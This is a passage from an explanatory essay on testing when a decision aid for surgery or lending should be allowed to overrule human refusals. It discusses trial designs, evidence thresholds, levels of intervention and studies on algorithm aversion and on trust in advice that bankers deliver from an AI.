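The aid should be tested on the same kind of refusals it will later override, so if surgeons will see its prediction in normal use, they should also see it in the test. A surgeon who declines before seeing the prediction may have misjudged the odds. One who still declines after seeing a predicted 80% chance of success is more likely to have information that the aid lacks.

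### Getting results for cases that people refuse

A randomised trial gives the clearest answer. Whenever the aid recommends operating and the surgeon would decline, a computer randomly chooses whose recommendation to follow. This is ethical only if there is real doubt about which option is better and the patient is willing to accept either. The trial can therefore test letting the aid overrule surgeons, but not patients who refuse surgery.

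A trial also shows what happens after a refusal, which matters when declining carries its own risk. Suppose 80% of patients do well after an operation and 70% do well without one. If the hospital already knew the second figure, 62 operations might be enough to show that operating is better, but if it has to estimate both, it needs about 143 patients in each group.

When failure does little harm or can be reversed, a pilot may be enough. A bank could make small loans to some of the applicants its loan officers rejected. It should choose them at random, because the officers would probably pick the most promising. Even then, the result might not hold for larger loans, since people who repay €500 may not be able to repay €20,000.

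If nobody will run an experiment, differences between decision-makers can help, as they did in the bail studies. Suppose two surgeons each see 100 similar patients for whom the aid recommends surgery:

| Surgeon | Operations | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 54 |
| Lenient | 80 | 66 |
| Difference | 20 | 12 |

If the two surgeons are equally skilled, and the lenient one accepts every kind of patient that the strict one does, then the lenient surgeon's 20 extra operations succeeded 60% of the time. This estimate applies only to patients whom the strict surgeon refuses and the lenient one accepts.

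Such estimates are easy to make but very noisy. To estimate the 60% figure to within 10 percentage points, the hospital would need about 1,900 patients per surgeon. If it could observe the results of refused cases directly, fewer than 100 would be enough.

### The observed rate or the lower end of the interval?

After the test, the hospital needs a rule for deciding whether the aid may overrule surgeons. It could require the observed success rate to be above 70%, or it could require the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 70%. With 62 test cases, the first rule requires at least 44 successes and the second at least 50.

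| True success rate | Chance that the observed rate is above 70% | Chance that the lower end is above 70% | Average total from overriding the next 100 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 53% | gain of 1,000 |
| 60% | 5% | under 0.1% | loss of 1,000 |

The stricter rule does much worse than the looser one when the aid is good. If the true rate is 80%, the stricter rule blocks a useful override 47% of the time. Over the next 100 cases, it misses about 38 successes on average, compared with two or three under the looser rule. It also avoids nine or ten failures, but at these payoffs that isn't nearly enough to make up for the missed successes.

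In return, the stricter rule prevents a harmful override in about 5% of tests when the true rate is 60%. If a hospital cares only about the average payoff and assumes the true rate is either 60% or 80%, it should therefore use the stricter rule only if it thinks 60% is at least nine times as likely.

There are still good reasons to demand strong evidence. The hospital may have tested several aids and picked the one with the best results, which probably overstate how well it works. The hospital may also find it hard to withdraw the aid's power to overrule people once everyone is used to it. And if a failure could kill someone who would otherwise have lived, many people would want stronger evidence than a comparison of average outcomes would require.

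The hospital can also choose something in between. If 80% of tested cases succeed, an 80% interval excludes a 70% success rate after 27 cases, and a 99% interval excludes it after 107. Choosing the interval means deciding how to weigh missed successes against avoidable failures, so a statistician shouldn't make that choice alone.

The hospital should fix the number of cases in advance, whatever rule it chooses. If it recalculates the interval after every case and stops as soon as the aid passes, a bad aid gets many chances to pass by luck. Repeated checks for drift have the same problem.

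### From showing the odds to a binding decision

An institution can push people towards the aid's choice without forcing them to take it. The stronger the push, the better the evidence should be, particularly if failure is permanent. A reasonable scale might look like this:

| Form of intervention | Evidence needed if failure can be undone | Evidence needed if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the odds | calibration in similar places | calibration in recent local cases |
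| Making the aid's choice the default | calibration in recent local cases | an observed success rate above break-even in disagreement cases |
| Requiring a written reason to decline | calibration near break-even in recent local cases | an observed success rate above break-even in disagreement cases |
| Requiring a second opinion before declining | an observed success rate above break-even in disagreement cases | the same, from a larger test |
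| A binding decision | an 80% interval above break-even in disagreement cases | a 95% or 99% interval above it, and consent from whoever bears the failure |

Showing the odds, as the American kidney tool does, leaves people free to ignore them. A default is stronger because it takes effect unless somebody changes it. Defaults are convenient for a loan officer with hundreds of routine applications, but dangerous in surgery, where a tired doctor might let a permanent decision go through without thinking.

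Requiring a written reason makes declining slower and leaves a record, which the hospital can later use to check which reasons went with cases that would have failed. But people who dislike paperwork may accept cases they should decline, or write "clinical judgment" every time.

A second opinion can be much better than an override, because it uses what people know. In the earlier example, people refused 60% of the failures and only 10% of the successes, so only 8 of the 20 refused cases would have succeeded. A second doctor who is equally good and judges independently would accept 12 of those 20 cases, and on average about 7 of the 12 would succeed. Of the 8 she refuses, only about 10% would succeed. With the example's payoffs, acting on all 20 cases gains 80 in total, while acting only on those she accepts gains about 430.

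This works only if she is independent. If she knows that a respected colleague has already refused, or if she learned the same bad habits at the same hospital, her agreement is much weaker evidence. The hospital should ask for her opinion before telling her about his.

An aid needs the strongest evidence if its decisions are binding, because people lose the chance to catch its mistakes. Even where the law allows binding decisions, staff should be able to stop one when they see an obvious fault, such as a score based on the wrong patient's file. They should also keep recording what they would have done. Otherwise the hospital can't tell when they disagreed with the aid, and so can't check whether overruling them still helps.

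### Letting people adjust the prediction

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* also tested how much control people need before they will accept an algorithm. The researchers asked 288 people to forecast how high-school students had ranked on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy, and told them that a statistical model's forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants then chose between using the model's forecasts and using only their own. Only 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

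The size of the adjustment hardly mattered. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change it. That rose to 71% when they could adjust it by 10 or 5 percentiles, and to 68% when they could adjust it by only 2.

In the final round of a third experiment, people who chose to make limited adjustments to the model's forecasts missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used the forecasts unchanged (18.2). People who chose to adjust the forecasts freely missed by 20.3, and those who relied on their own forecasts missed by 24.5. So limited adjustments did little harm, and they helped mainly by keeping people from abandoning the model.

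In a further experiment, being able to adjust another person's forecasts, rather than a machine's, also raised the share of people willing to use them, from 21% to 41%. None of these experiments focused on professional forecasters, who may be more attached to their own methods. Dietvorst and his co-authors accept that tight limits could reduce accuracy when people know something important that the algorithm doesn't.

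A hospital could similarly let a surgeon move the predicted chance of success by up to 5 percentage points before comparing it with the patient's break-even. If the break-even is 70% and the aid predicts 73%, she can still decline to operate. If it predicts 80%, she needs a second opinion to decline. She would also need a way to report big exceptions, since 5 points is far too small an adjustment for a case like Professor Glotz's broken leg.

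### The same advice from a banker

Who delivers the advice can matter too. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, ran a field experiment with customers of a large German savings bank. An AI model assessed a set of personal loans, and 27 bankers saw its risk ratings before giving their own advice. The researchers offered 130 customers €100 to invest in each of ten loans, and paid some of them according to the result of one randomly chosen decision. Customers made each decision once on their own and again after receiving advice. Some got the AI's advice, some got advice from a banker who had worked with the AI, and others got that same banker's advice with no mention of the AI.

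Customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when a banker had worked with the AI than when the AI had worked alone. The difference was about 21 points for riskier loans and not clearly above zero for safer ones. Hiding the AI's role had no significant effect, so the banker's presence probably reassured people.

The advice was right for seven of the ten loans with or without the banker. Customers who got the banker's version still earned more because the advice was good enough to be worth following. Yang and colleagues put the gain at about 45%, but they measured earnings on a logarithmic scale, which gives a lot of weight to investments that lost nearly everything. They also warn that the same trust could hurt customers if the AI were unreliable.

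The experiment measured how often people followed advice, including advice not to invest, so it doesn't show that a human adviser makes people bolder. If one did, the benefit would depend on how often the investments the aid recommends succeed. Suppose a friendly banker persuades people to invest in 15 more of every 100 cases where they disagree with the aid, and a success gains 30 while a failure loses 70. In total, people would gain 150 on average if 80% of those 15 investments succeed, but lose 150 if only 60% do. A bank that tracks only how often customers follow its advice would record the same result either way.
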